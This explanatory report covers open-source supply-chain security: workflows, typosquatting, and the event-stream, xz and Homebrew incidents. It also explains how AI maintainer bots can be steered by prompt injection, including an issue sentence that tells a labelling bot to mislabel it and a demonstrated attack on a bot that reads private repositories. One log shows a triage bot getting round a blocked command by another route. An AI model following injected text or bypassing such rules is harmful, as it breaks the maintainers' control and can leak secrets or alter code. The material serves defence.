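# AI maintainer bots and the security of the open-source software supply chain

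## How open-source code reaches its users, and where AI bots now sit

Open-source software is software whose source code anyone may read, copy and change. Most people install it as packages from a registry, a public service such as npm (for JavaScript) or PyPI (for Python). A package usually depends on others, so installing one can bring in code from dozens of projects. The software supply chain is all the people, machines and services between the person who writes a piece of code and the computer that runs it. An attacker who alters the code anywhere along that chain can reach everyone further down.

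Maintainers are the people who can accept changes to a project or publish its releases, and many are volunteers. Some of them now run AI maintainer bots, programs built on large language models that sort, answer, review or change what contributors submit. Such a bot reads text from strangers while holding some of the project's authority. The possible harm depends on where the bot sits in the supply chain and what it can access or change there.

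### From a proposal to an installed package

A user of a small date-handling library might notice that it gets leap years wrong. If the library is on GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site that is the largest host of open-source projects, she can open an issue, which is a public report, or a pull request, which is a public proposal to change the code. On most projects, anyone with an account can do either. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) describes the usual division of roles, in which outsiders propose changes and maintainers with privileged access decide what goes in. The user cannot write to the original project, so she works on her own copy, called a fork.

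Opening the pull request usually starts a workflow, an automated job that the repository runs in response to an event. This workflow runs the project's tests on her changed code, often before any maintainer has read it. The run has very few permissions, so the project doesn't need to trust her much. If she is a first-time contributor, the run also waits by default until a maintainer approves it, according to *pull_request vs pull_request_target in GitHub Actions*, a guide from RunsOn, a vendor of workflow infrastructure.

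A maintainer then reads the change and judges it partly by who sent it. Raskin and colleagues cite earlier research finding that a contributor's reputation, past dealings with the project and responsiveness during review all affected whether a pull request was merged. If the maintainer merges the change, it enters the default branch, the main version of the code. The project's workflows then treat the contributor's line exactly like one a maintainer wrote.

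The build then turns the source into a package. This step is also usually a workflow, and the package can be compromised through the machine that runs it, the build tools, the other packages it pulls in or any files it reuses from earlier runs. To publish the package, the workflow or a maintainer presents a release credential, which is a secret or short-lived token that lets its holder publish under the project's name. The registry can check the credential, but it can't judge, as a maintainer could, whether the package contains the code it should. Trusted publishing replaces the stored password with a short-lived identity token for one named workflow, and provenance attestations record where a package came from. In May 2026 GitHub, which owns npm, added an optional npm setting that holds a new version until a maintainer approves it with a second authentication factor.

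The last step is the user's machine. Someone who installs the library trusts its name, the registry and, usually without thinking about it, the maintainers of every package it depends on. npm long allowed a package to run its own scripts during installation, before anyone had used the package. In June 2026, GitHub announced that npm version 12 would turn those scripts off by default because attackers used them to steal credentials quickly.

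A person normally reads the code at only one point on this path, the review before the merge. Every later step relies on a person or program having the right authority. An attacker can try to get bad code past the reviewer, or bypass the reviewer by taking over a build or a release credential. AI maintainer bots matter to both approaches because some help with the review and many run inside workflows.

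### Workflows, tokens and the build cache

*Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes how GitHub Actions, GitHub's system for workflows, works. A workflow is a file in the repository that runs one or more jobs when an event occurs, such as a new issue, a pull request or a scheduled time. Each job runs on a machine called a runner and consists of ordered steps. A step either executes commands or calls an action, a reusable component that somebody else may have written. Steps can read the event's details as data, including the title and body of an issue exactly as a stranger typed them.

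Every run also receives an access token for the repository. The token allows either reading only or both reading and writing, depending on the event and the settings. Maintainers can store other secrets for workflows to use, such as a cloud account key or a release credential.

GitHub offers two pull request events with confusingly similar names, `pull_request` and `pull_request_target`. The first runs an outsider's submission with few rights. The second runs with the project's own rights so that a workflow can label or comment on an outsider's pull request, which a read-only token would not permit. The table combines the accounts in GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* and the RunsOn guide for pull requests from forks.

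| | Few rights (`pull_request`) | Project's rights (`pull_request_target`) |
|---|---|---|
| Workflow file | The contributor's version | The project's version, from the default branch |
| Repository token | Read-only | Read and write |
| Project secrets | Withheld | Available |
| Approval for a first-time contributor | Needed by default | Not needed |
| Default branch's build cache | No writing | Reading only, by default, since June 2026 |

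The privileged event is safe as long as the workflow runs only the project's own code. Developers often break that condition because their tests need a secret. They choose the event that supplies secrets and then use it to run the contributor's code, which gives a stranger's build script access to the project's token. GitHub calls this a "pwn request" and considers it the root cause of several supply-chain compromises. In November 2026, two security developers at the Python Software Foundation also warned about triggers that let strangers start workflows that may have access to secrets, according to Slashdot's *Python Devs Document 'De-fanging Dangerous Triggers In GitHub Actions'* (2026).

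GitHub has been closing this gap in stages. In June 2026, the standard component for fetching code began to refuse a fork's code in such workflows unless the maintainer explicitly opts out (GitHub, 2026). This restriction does not cover code that a workflow fetches by other means, or workflows that start from a comment on an issue. GitHub's *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026) describes a stronger measure. From that date, a month later than first planned, public repositories were to block the event unless their owners had set a policy that allows it.

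The build cache is a less obvious link between the two levels of trust. It holds files, typically downloaded packages or half-finished build products, that one workflow saves so another can run faster. Until June 2026, GitHub let workflows write to the default branch's cache even when an outsider had started them with a comment or a pull request. According to GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026), an outsider who gained influence over a minor workflow could leave a tampered file in the cache, and a trusted workflow would later restore it and run it with production secrets present. The minor workflow needed no valuable secrets of its own. GitHub now gives workflows started by outsiders read-only access to that cache, though a project can switch writing back on.

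### Why maintainers turned to bots

To contribute to an open-source project, a newcomer used to have to join a mailing list, learn the local customs and format a patch correctly. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* (2026) argues that this effort kept some good people out but also filtered for those who had engaged with the project. Pull requests reduced the effort required, and generative AI has nearly eliminated it.

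Developers merged about 25 million pull requests a month across GitHub in January 2023 and now merge more than 90 million, according to GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*. More than 40% of pull requests in September 2026, some 110 million, began with an AI agent's first draft, up from 17% in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). These figures cover all of GitHub, including commercial work, so they are a better measure of how people now write software than of how many pull requests volunteer maintainers receive.

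Andrew Lamb, a maintainer of the query engine Apache DataFusion, counted about 300 open pull requests in the summer and 500 by mid-October (*Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, Lamb 2026). The number of accounts opening their first pull request each month more than tripled between June and October. One account opened 12 pull requests in under three hours. On some days the project's automated tests waited more than seven hours for a free machine. Lamb had always felt that a contributor's effort earned a proper review, but he stopped following that rule once most new submissions seemed to come from short prompts to a coding agent.

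A Linux Foundation survey gives a rough idea of how typical DataFusion is. The 234 contributors and maintainers surveyed estimated that about one in four pull requests was low-quality or AI-generated, and close to a third on projects with more than 50 contributors (Zorz, 2026, *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*). The sample is small, the estimates are from memory, and the category combines bad work with machine-written work that may be good.

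Raskin and colleagues searched 10,000 popular repositories for pull requests that maintainers had marked, in the title or with a label, as AI slop, meaning low-value generated material. The monthly number rose from 62 in January 2026 to 342 in May and then stayed near that level. Only 76 of the repositories had any, and two of those accounted for more than 40% of the total, which suggests that the load falls very unevenly. Most maintainers who close a bad pull request presumably don't label it, so the count is best treated as a minimum.

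Machine-written reports are not always worse than human-written ones, though even good reports take maintainers time to read. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer tool curl, said in 2025 that worthless AI-written vulnerability reports were overwhelming his project. Zorz noted that by April 2026 Stenberg said those had stopped and good reports were arriving in growing numbers, nearly all of them written with AI help.

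So maintainers have turned to AI too. Three in four maintainers in the Linux Foundation survey use AI tools to help vet submissions, usually to summarise a change or look for logic errors. Some consult an assistant privately, which gives a stranger's text no way to affect the repository directly. Other projects have gone much further. *PRs NOT Welcome* (MacManus, 2026) reports that the maintainers of Vercel's AI SDK, a toolkit with more than 20 million npm downloads a week, brought in agents in late June 2026 to work through a backlog of over 1,000 open issues and almost 800 pull requests. In the arrangement MacManus calls typical, a team of agents sorts a submission, reproduces the bug, writes a fix and reviews it, and a human merges it.

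The person who gives the final approval may not read the code closely. Lamb has seen it become more common for maintainers to approve pull requests seemingly only because a coding agent approved them, and he thinks the code is worse for it. Where that happens, the only step where a person was supposed to read the code has become partly automatic.

### Fixed-rule bots and language-model bots

Open-source projects have long used bots. Dependabot, GitHub's dependency updater, checks for new versions of the packages a project uses and opens pull requests to update them. Since July 2026 it has waited until an ordinary release is three days old, so that others have time to notice a malicious one, but it still opens pull requests for security fixes immediately. Another common bot labels pull requests according to which files they change, for example adding a documentation label to changes in the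 documentation folder. Its rules are in a file on the default branch, which a contributor can't change. Fixed-rule bots can do damage when the rules are bad, but they don't interpret prose, so nobody can use it to manipulate them.

A bot built on a language model receives its task in ordinary language and interprets what it reads according to that task, so it can tell a duplicate report from a new one or explain to a newcomer what is missing. Many of these bots can also edit files, run commands and post comments, though their permissions vary widely between projects.

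The main AI companies each supply a ready-made action for running their models in a workflow. As of September 2026, a GitHub code search in *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) found roughly 30,300 public workflow files that referenced Anthropic's Claude Code Action, 2,200 that referenced OpenAI's Codex Action and 1,600 that referenced Google's Gemini CLI Action. The search doesn't establish how many of these workflows still run or how many a stranger can trigger. Wang and colleagues collected 13,392 workflows from 10,792 repositories, each using at least one of about a thousand AI-assisted actions. The two counts used different methods and can't be added together, but by either count the practice extends to thousands of projects.

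### Prompt injection

Prompt injection means placing text in material a model reads so that the model treats the text as an instruction. A harmless example is a labelling bot from the repository of OpenAI's Codex tool, which Wang and colleagues describe in simplified form. When somebody opens an issue, the bot's first job sends the issue's title and body to the model, along with the maintainers' request to choose suitable labels. A second job applies whatever labels the model returns.

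Suppose someone reports a spelling mistake in the manual and adds a sentence asking the program that sorts reports to label it as a critical crash. A person would ignore the request and file the report under documentation. A language model receives the maintainers' request and the stranger's sentence as one run of text, and it may follow the wrong one. If it does, a maintainer can correct the label with a click. The stranger needs no programming skill and doesn't have to break into anything. This attack works through meaning, as Wang and colleagues stress, whereas older attacks that insert commands into a script depend on exact syntax.

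The potential harm grows with what else the bot can access and do. Isbarov and colleagues use the term "lethal trifecta", which the programmer Simon Willison introduced in 2025 for a system that combines exposure to untrusted content, access to private data and a way to communicate with the outside. If a bot has all three, a stranger can ask it for a secret and read the secret in a public comment. Theft is hard if any one is missing. A bot that reads strangers' text and can post replies, but holds nothing private, can at worst post something foolish. A bot that holds secrets but has no way to send anything out can't leak them, even if it is misled. A bot that works only on the maintainers' own text gives outsiders no way to mislead it.

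An AI maintainer bot can easily have all three parts of the trifecta. Its job is to read issues and pull requests, its workflow supplies a token and perhaps other secrets, and its replies are public. Many bots can also write to the repository, which the trifecta doesn't cover. If misled, such a bot could alter the project directly, without leaking anything first.

GitHub's advice on privileged workflows is that a workflow with access to secrets may inspect a stranger's code as data but must never execute it. This separation works well enough for a conventional script, but it is much weaker for a language model, because text that the bot only reads can change what it does next. The default block that GitHub scheduled for December 2026 does not fully solve this problem, because it applies to `pull_request_target`, and a bot that answers new issues starts from a different event.

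## Older routes: lookalike names, handed-over projects, patient contributors and merge bots

Attackers were getting harmful code into open-source packages long before any project ran an AI bot. Some published packages with names similar to those of popular packages. Others persuaded tired maintainers to give them release rights, in one case after more than a year of useful work. In 2021 a researcher showed that a simple rule-based bot would merge a stranger's change without anyone reviewing it. Preparation took from about a day to more than two years, and in the two most serious cases someone found the harmful code more or less by accident.

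### Lookalike names

A package registry delivers whatever package has the name the user typed. In typosquatting, an attacker publishes a harmful package under a name easily mistaken for a popular one and waits for people to install it by mistake. The attack doesn't involve the real project, so even if its maintainers review every change carefully, they can't protect a user who gets the name wrong.

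In *typosquatting package managers* (2016), Nikolai Tschacher measured how often people make that mistake. For his bachelor's thesis at the University of Hamburg, he uploaded 214 packages with misleading names to PyPI, npm and RubyGems, the registry for the Ruby language. The experiment ran from early November 2015 to late January 2016, according to Help Net Security's *How programmers can be tricked into running bad code*. Each package contained a small program that ran during installation and sent some facts about the machine to a university server. The server received reports from 17,289 different addresses, a few of them on government and military networks. On at least 43.6% of these machines the program had administrator rights, so a criminal could have taken full control of them.

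PyPI accounted for 15,221 of the machines, RubyGems for 1,631 and npm for 525. The average package got 92 installations, but urllib2 got 3,929 in almost two weeks. urllib2 is the name of a module that came with Python itself, so nobody had registered it on PyPI, and people were trying to install something they already had. Typosquatting therefore also catches people who type correctly but are wrong about which packages exist. Tschacher couldn't tell how much the university's name had deterred security researchers from interrupting him, and a criminal might have had less time before being stopped.

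A real attack began on 19 July 2017, when a user named hacktask published a package called crossenv. Its name was close to that of cross-env, a build tool many JavaScript developers used. Hacktask also published several dozen other packages with names close to those of well-known ones. When someone installed crossenv, it copied the machine's environment variables, settings that often include passwords and access keys, and sent them to the attacker's server. Another user noticed this and told the npm registry on Twitter on 1 August, 13 days after publication. npm removed about 40 packages and advised anyone who had installed one to replace their credentials.

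Few people seem to have installed crossenv by mistake. npm counted 679 downloads up to the end of July, but most came from mirrors, which automatically copy every new version of every package, and crossenv had 16 versions. npm estimated that at most 50 were real installations. *typosquatting in package managers* (2025), a later overview, reports more than 700 affected hosts, but that figure looks like the download count.

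New package names went live without any check. npm said in 2017 that it was considering one, but such a check is hard to design. *Security Issues in Language-based Software Ecosystems* (2019) found 326,000 pairs of npm packages whose names differed by a single character. Most very short names are one character away from another name, so the researchers manually reviewed pairs with names of ten characters or more. They judged 89 pairs innocent and one malicious. Another ten were empty, suspiciously similar or impossible to assess. A rule against similar names would mostly have affected honest authors.

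It would also have missed many attacks. When PyPI's developers discussed such a rule, an analysis of 40 past typosquats found that only 18 were within two edits of the name they imitated, according to *typosquatting in package managers*. The others used changes such as swapping two words or adding a plausible ending. The same overview mentions a harmless lookalike, a Ruby package called bundle, which since 2011 has only installed bundler, the package people actually wanted. It has 8 million downloads, so even if mirrors account for a good share of them, many people still get the name wrong.

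Newer detectors look at more than the name. *ConfuGuard* (Jiang, Çakar and colleagues, 2025) added information such as a package's documentation, maintainers and version history, which cut the share of false alarms from 77% to 13%. In its first three months of use at a security company, the tool found 301 packages that analysts confirmed as attacks. Jiang and colleagues also reviewed 240 earlier attacks on npm. In 32 of them, the attacker published a harmless package first and added the malware at least five days later, so a single check at registration would have missed all 32.

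Registries have become faster at cleaning up. In March 2024 attackers uploaded over 500 lookalike packages to PyPI in two waves, according to a count by the security firm Check Point reported in TechTarget. PyPI's operators responded on 28 March by suspending new accounts and new projects for more than ten hours (Python Infrastructure, *PyPI New User Registration and New Project Creation Temporarily Suspended*, 2024). PyPI now flags possible typosquats when someone creates a project. In 2025 it handled 66% of its malware reports within four hours and 92% within a day, according to PyPI (2025). These times are measured from when someone reports the malware, so they exclude the time before anyone noticed it.

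Nobody has a reliable total for malicious open-source packages. Sonatype's *Open Source Malware at the Gate* reports more than 454,600 new ones in 2025. For the same year, the security firm ReversingLabs counted a little over 10,000, according to Security Boulevard's *Open Source Malware Instances Increased 73% in 2025* (2026). *Open Source, Open Threats?* (2025) used public advisories to count 4,456 from 2017 to early 2025, 99% of them on npm and PyPI. The three totals cover every kind of malicious package, and they differ so much that the sources must have counted different things. Comparing the series with each other is therefore meaningless, though a rise or fall within one may still mean something.

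It's also unclear how many of these packages are lookalikes. OpenSourceMalware's *The Software Supply Chain Malware Landscape* (2026) draws on a database of more than 166,000 threats. OpenSourceMalware found that attackers had created most newly discovered malicious packages themselves, and these include typosquats. Hijacked releases of well-known packages get most of the attention, however. Its analysts warn that some common defences do little against attacker-created packages. Pinning, for example, keeps a user on a version of a package she already trusts, which doesn't help if she has asked for the wrong package.

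*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) describes a newer variant, slopsquatting, in which attackers register package names that coding models invent and recommend to developers. *PackMonitor* (2026) summarises an early evaluation of 16 models, in which 19.7% of the recommended packages did not exist. The models invented 205,474 different names in all.

### event-stream: a package changes hands

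A typosquatter has to wait for mistakes. An attacker who controls a real package reaches everyone who installs it correctly.

event-stream was a small npm package for handling streams of data. It averaged about two million downloads a week in 2018, according to Arvanitis, Ntousakis and colleagues, in *A Systematic Analysis of the Event-Stream Incident*, and more than 1,600 other packages depended on it. Its author, Dominic Tarr, had lost interest. In his *statement on event-stream compromise* (2018) he explained that he had written it for fun, while learning, and no longer used it. He got "literally nothing" from maintaining a popular package except the responsibility.

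A user named right9ctrl emailed Tarr and offered to take over event-stream, as iTnews' *Unknown dev gets rights to popular module, adds crypto stealer* reported. Tarr thought right9ctrl wanted to help, and agreed. He had shared publishing rights before, as npm authors had commonly done since the registry's early days. From then on, everyone who installed a new version of event-stream was trusting a person they had probably never heard of.

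On 9 September 2018 the new maintainer released version 3.3.6, which depended on another package, called flatmap-stream. That package appears to have performed the function it was named for, but the attacker had also hidden encrypted code in it, in a file that looked like test data. According to npm's *Details about the event-stream incident* (2018), the hidden code became active only when developers at Copay, a cryptocurrency wallet, built a new release of their app. The altered app then stole the account details and private keys of customers who held more than 100 bitcoin or 1,000 units of Bitcoin Cash, a related currency.

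Copay at first believed that no altered build had reached the public, but later confirmed that it had released the code in versions 5.0.2 to 5.1.0. The attack therefore got through two organisations' releases, and in both cases the people making the releases were authorised to do so.

The attacker's code was exposed because it used an outdated function, which caused a strange warning in another tool that relied on event-stream, according to *The event-stream vulnerability* by CNCF, a foundation for cloud software. Ayrton Sparling, a user, noticed the odd dependency and reported it on 20 November. The npm security team heard about it on the morning of 26 November and removed both the dependency and the affected version of event-stream. Snyk's *Malicious code found in npm package event-stream downloaded 8 million times* reports that the code went undetected for two and a half months. CNCF reports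 almost two months but estimates 12 million downloads. Neither download figure is a good measure of the harm, because nearly all of those copies were inert.

Many people blamed Tarr for handing a popular package to a stranger. *stamping on eventstream* argues against looking for a single root cause, and the details support that view. No second person had to approve a new maintainer's first releases, and adding a brand-new dependency to an old, stable package didn't trigger any review. Tarr suggested that companies should pay maintainers or that people who depend on a package should help maintain it, and he preferred the second. Either would have made it more likely that someone read right9ctrl's changes carefully.

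### xz-utils: two years of useful work

xz-utils is a set of compression tools that Lasse Collin had maintained since the 2000s, unpaid and mostly alone. Linux distributions, the organisations that assemble Linux systems from thousands of packages, use it almost everywhere. Several of them, including Debian and Fedora, had also modified their SSH server, the program through which administrators log in to a machine remotely, in a way that caused it to load xz's code library. Someone who controlled xz could therefore reach the logins on a very large number of servers.

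Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs the attack from public emails and code. An account in the name of Jia Tan sent its first patch, a trivial file of editor settings, on 29 October 2021. More patches followed, and they seem fine even in hindsight. Collin merged the first of them in February 2022.

Then other people began to complain. In April 2022 somebody called Jigar Kumar wrote to the project's mailing list that patches sat there for years, although Collin had by then accepted four of Jia Tan's. In May somebody called Dennis Ens asked whether the Java version of xz still had a maintainer. In June Kumar wrote that nothing would improve until the project had a new maintainer. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems and that people should remember this was "an unpaid hobby project". Ens answered that he was sorry to hear it and asked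 why Collin didn't pass the project on. Kumar's and Ens's names and email addresses appear almost nowhere else on the internet, and Cox thinks they were probably fake identities created to push Collin into giving Jia Tan more control. On 29 June Collin wrote that Jia Tan was practically a co-maintainer already.

Jia Tan gained rights over the project in stages during the next 18 months or so. The account joined the project's GitHub organisation in October 2022 and was merging changes directly by the end of December. In March 2023 Jia Tan published a first release and, two days later, arranged to receive bug reports from Google's automated testing service. In January 2024 Jia Tan moved the project's website to a place the account controlled. An overworked maintainer could reasonably have welcomed each of these steps from a colleague with a long record of reliable work.

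The attack itself began on 23 February 2024, when Jia Tan added binary test files to the repository that nobody could usefully read. A compression project needs damaged and unusual files for its tests, and according to notes written long before Jia Tan arrived, many of this project's test files had no readable source. The new files contained most of a backdoor, a hidden way into any system that ran it. Jia Tan published version 5.6.0 the next day.

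The files in the repository were harmless until a modified build script activated them. Jia Tan put that script only in the release archive, the bundle of source code from which distributions build their packages, so anyone who read only the repository would have missed it. The extra script did not look suspicious because release archives normally contain some generated files that aren't in the repository. Jia Tan had created and signed the archives, as the person who makes a release is supposed to do. The missing control was a routine comparison between the archive and the public source, with an explanation for every difference.

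Jia Tan then tried to get the new version into the distributions quickly. Debian added it to its development branch within two days, and Jia Tan emailed a Fedora developer to ask for the same. One possible reason for the hurry is that on 29 February a developer proposed a change to another component that would have stopped the SSH server from loading xz's library. The proposal was accepted on 5 March. Some distributions had also begun to see errors from a memory-checking tool. Jia Tan published a supposed fix and then version 5.6.1, with an adjusted backdoor. On 25 March an account called Hans Jansen asked Debian to adopt 5.6.1, and more unknown accounts supported the request. Debian adopted it on 27 March.

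Andres Freund found the backdoor the next day. He had noticed that SSH logins on his Debian system were using a lot of processor time and that a failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He also remembered odd errors from the memory checker, and kept looking. At first he assumed that someone had tampered with Debian's package, but then he realised that the project's own releases were compromised. He told the public on 29 March in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024), where he pointed out that he was not a security researcher.

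Freund found the backdoor 33 days after the first release that contained it. By then the affected versions had reached mostly test editions of Linux, such as the Fedora 40 beta. On a system that met the backdoor's conditions, the attacker could have run any command without logging in. The Intercept (2024) wrote that Freund had averted a large-scale catastrophe, which seems fair, since the next stable editions would have gone to far more machines. The discovery depended on a half-second delay in logins. A more efficient backdoor would not have caused that delay, and there is no sign that any formal review was about to catch it.

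Cox called the xz attack apparently the first serious known supply-chain attack on widely used open-source software. Whether it was the first depends on what counts as serious, since the event-stream attacker had already got code into a finished wallet app. The xz attacker was certainly aiming at a much wider range of targets.

GitHub suspended both maintainers' accounts and restored Collin's on 2 April. Collin, who posts as Larhzu, kept a public record of the incident in *xz backdoor* (2024). Jia Tan had access only to what the project kept on GitHub, never to Collin's main website or his own copy of the repository. Collin reviewed the code and published clean releases on 29 May. On 15 April, OpenJS and OpenSSF, two foundations that support open-source projects, warned of a similar takeover attempt that had failed. Openwall (2024) relayed the warning to the security mailing list where Freund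 had posted. So xz was probably not the only project to get offers of this kind.

### Homebrew: a bot that merged on its own

The attackers behind event-stream and xz both had to gain a person's trust. In April 2021 a security researcher showed that this was no longer necessary on one large project.

Homebrew is a package manager, mainly for Apple computers. Its casks are short files of code that describe where to download an application and how to install it. Most changes to casks are pull requests that update the version number after an application has a new release. Homebrew had automated the handling of these with two bots, neither of which used a language model. If a pull request changed only the version, the first bot reviewed and approved it, and the approval prompted the second to merge it.

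The rule was sensible, but the review bot relied on a third-party component to work out which lines a pull request had changed. Homebrew's *security incident disclosure* (2021) explains that a carefully written change could make this component ignore the offending lines. The bot would then find no violation and approve the pull request. An attacker could have added any code to a cask this way, and Homebrew would have distributed it to users.

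The researcher reported the flaw on 18 April, a day after finding it, and with Homebrew's permission demonstrated it by adding a harmless message to a single cask. The bots merged his pull request about an hour after he began, and the maintainers reversed it roughly an hour later. In that time, the message appeared on the computers of people who had never installed the cask's application, because some Homebrew commands loaded every cask. Homebrew told its users they didn't need to do anything.

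A stranger's change could be merged without a person reviewing it. Homebrew removed both bots, revoked its bots' write access to the cask repositories and required a maintainer to review every cask change manually. It also trained more maintainers to help with the work the bots had been doing.

The rule has largely lasted. Homebrew's current security guide still requires human review of changes to packages. The one exception covers Homebrew's own client program, where a workflow can approve only a lead maintainer's pull request, and only if it has waited at least 48 hours without human review, has passed the tests and a review by GitHub's AI assistant, and doesn't touch sensitive files. A person must still publish a release before the change reaches most users. Homebrew's maintainers also decide which package names exist, so they can reject a lookalike before anyone can install it.

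### What the attackers had to spend

The table shows what each of the four attacks required. The times are calendar time, and nobody knows how many hours of work went into any of the attacks. Whoever ran the Jia Tan account may have been working on other projects as well.

| | Preparation | Skill | Exposure | Time until someone noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| crossenv | A registry account and some similar names | Low | One disposable account | 13 days |
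| event-stream | An email and, at most, a few days as maintainer | Low for the takeover, high for the hidden code | Emails to the owner, releases under one name | About ten weeks |
| xz-utils | Almost 28 months from first patch to backdoored release | Very high | Years of public emails and code under several names | 33 days |
| Homebrew (demonstration) | About a day | Moderate | One public pull request | The researcher reported it himself |

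Typosquatting is easy to try and to repeat. npm banned hacktask's email address but admitted that this would hardly stop its owner from coming back with another. But each attempt achieves little. crossenv reached at most 50 machines, and the attacker could not choose whose. Typosquatters compensate by publishing many packages, or by leaving a package harmless for a while so that it attracts users.

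The event-stream takeover took little effort for what it achieved. *stamping on eventstream* dates the offer to September 2018, and the harmful dependency appeared on the 9th of that month. The attacker didn't have to build a reputation because Tarr was glad to be rid of the package. Most of the effort must have gone into finding a package that Copay used and writing code that stayed inactive everywhere else.

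The xz attack mainly required patience. The attacker's account could publish releases for 11 months before it published a bad one. Freund's message then made more than two years of careful work worthless within a day, and three days later Cox used the long public record that had earned Collin's trust to publish a detailed chronology. Anyone who wants to try this again has to start from nothing with a new name and another maintainer, and many attackers would find that too slow.

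The Homebrew researcher needed no history with the project and no sympathetic maintainer, only the ability to read the bot's public code and find a mistake in it. A criminal who found the same mistake would still have left a pull request in public view, but he could have used an account opened that morning and kept trying with other casks until someone understood what had happened.

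## What an AI maintainer bot can read and do

Homebrew's review bot followed a fixed rule, but nobody can list in advance everything a language model might do with its instructions. The project running the model does control what starts the workflow, who may start it, which text and tools the model gets, where its answer goes and which credentials it can reach. Those settings determine how much harm a misled bot can do.

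### The parts of a bot

Many bots run on a schedule. In *GH-AWTrace*, Khelifi, Li and colleagues (2026) collected logs from 6,040 bots built with GitHub Agentic Workflows, which turns a maintainer's plain-language description of a recurring task into a workflow. About 79% had run on a schedule, 5% in response to an issue and 3% in response to a comment. A scheduled bot can still expose its model to strangers' text, since a nightly run may read every issue that arrived that day.

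If a stranger's post can trigger the workflow, the workflow can check who wrote it before running the bot. In the USB library TinyUSB, only the owner, members and collaborators can summon Claude, so an outsider's comment never starts a run that holds the project's write token. A note in the workflow file gives this reason, in a copy hosted by Pigweed, Google's embedded-software project.

Anthropic's Claude Code Action has a similar built-in check. By default, only people with write access to the repository can start the action, according to *Security*, Anthropic's guide for projects that use it. Maintainers can turn the check off, but Anthropic calls this a significant risk and recommends it only for workflows with very few permissions, such as labelling. A bot that labels new issues needs to respond to people outside the project.

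*GHAgentCI* (Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes et al., 2026) found 9,265 workflows that used coding agents in active repositories in early October 2026, most of them for review or triage. Of the workflows that an issue or comment could start, 85% restricted who could start them, but only 19% explicitly set the permissions of the workflow's token. The rest relied on the repository's default permissions, which may be broader than the job requires.

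The model then receives the maintainers' instructions along with the material it will work on, such as an issue, a code change or a test log. The instructions had a median length of about 557 words across the 1,248 task descriptions examined in *Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows* (Khelifi, Oukhay and colleagues, 2026). In a sample of 288, only 9.4% dealt with prompt injection. Wang and colleagues don't count warnings about prompt injection as protection, because the model reads them together with any text from strangers.

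A project can also filter the text before the model sees it, though this may stop the bot from working. In one of the *GH-AWTrace* logs, a filter withheld an issue from a triage bot, and the bot reported that it couldn't read the content it was supposed to sort.

The model acts through tools, and even sorting bug reports can require powerful ones. Cloudflare's *How we built a software factory to drive Astro's GitHub issue count* describes a triage bot for Astro, a web framework, that downloads the example project a reporter supplies and tries to reproduce the bug. The bot therefore has to run code from strangers as well as read their reports.

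Blocking one tool may achieve little if another can do the same job. When a rule stopped the triage bot for Microsoft's PowerToys from publishing its summary with one command, the bot published it another way, according to another log that Khelifi and colleagues preserved. This was harmless because publishing the summary was the bot's task.

The model's answer may appear as a comment for people to read. A later step in the workflow may also use it as data, for example as a list of labels to apply.

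An AI maintainer bot may be able to reach credentials that the maintainers never meant it to use. By default, everything in a GitHub Actions run shares one level of trust, according to GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026). A bot that can run commands may therefore find access tokens in settings and files meant for other programs. Microsoft (2026) reported that Claude Code Action could expose a workflow's secrets when it processed untrusted content.

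GitHub Agentic Workflows keep the model away from those credentials. By default, the model runs in an isolated container without secrets and can only read from GitHub. To add a label or open a pull request, it puts a request in a queue, and a separate job with write permission later carries out the request if the maintainers have allowed that type. The triage bot for Apache CloudStack, a cloud-management system, works this way. Apache's published workflow file lets the model's job read the code and the issues but not change them.

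### A ladder of authority

The least powerful bots only apply labels. One such bot works on KubeStellar Console, a dashboard for managing computing clusters. When someone assigns an issue to GitHub's Copilot coding agent, the bot labels the issue as accepted for work. Its settings, which Khelifi and colleagues reproduce, allow at most three labels per run. Even a label can have wider effects if other automation responds to it.

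Other bots post comments, such as one at Home Assistant, a home-automation project, that compares the old and new versions of a dependency and posts its verdict. A bot that comments can complete the lethal trifecta if it also reads private material. According to Aident's *How to Secure GitHub Agentic Workflows Against Prompt Injection*, the firm Noma Security showed in July 2026 how a public issue could steer a bot that could read private repositories and post publicly. That bot ran on GitHub Agentic Workflows, which withholds write access from the model, but this did not prevent the attack.

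*AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) describes how review bots such as CodeRabbit, Sourcery and PR-Agent comment on individual lines and post review decisions. These reviews don't change code, but they can influence the maintainer's decision. Some bots also edit code after reviewing it. The search-software company Elastic describes in *Welcome to the agent factory* how its review bot starts another run to fix the problems it finds.

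PyTorch, a machine-learning library, has a tool called mergedog that handles pull requests after a maintainer approves them. If the tests fail, it calls Claude, which either adds a commit to fix the failure or, if the failure looks spurious, leaves the code alone. The tool then posts a summary of Claude's work and waits for the merge command, according to PyTorch's *mergedog* (2026). Any commit from Claude comes after the approval, so whoever gives the merge command needs to look at the code again.

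Bots can also propose edits to their own instructions. In Microsoft's .NET runtime project, one bot looks for test failures every 12 hours and another tries to fix them in draft pull requests. A third reads the maintainers' reactions and proposes changes to the instructions the other two follow. After maintainers rejected a fix to a cryptography test, the third bot proposed sending such cases to the people responsible for that code. A person reviewed and merged the new rule.

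On 24 July 2026 a user of Vercel's AI SDK asked for a way to exclude websites from the toolkit's web search. *Building a software factory for AI SDK* (Grammel and Dodds, 2026) describes how agents handled the request. One agent classified it, another analysed it, another wrote the code and opened a pull request, and a review agent approved the result. Grammel then read the agents' evidence and the code, merged the change and later merged adapted versions for two older releases. Because all the agents worked from the same user's request, the review agent's approval is probably weaker evidence than an independent reviewer's would be. The agents now write 25–35% of the pull requests the project merges each week.

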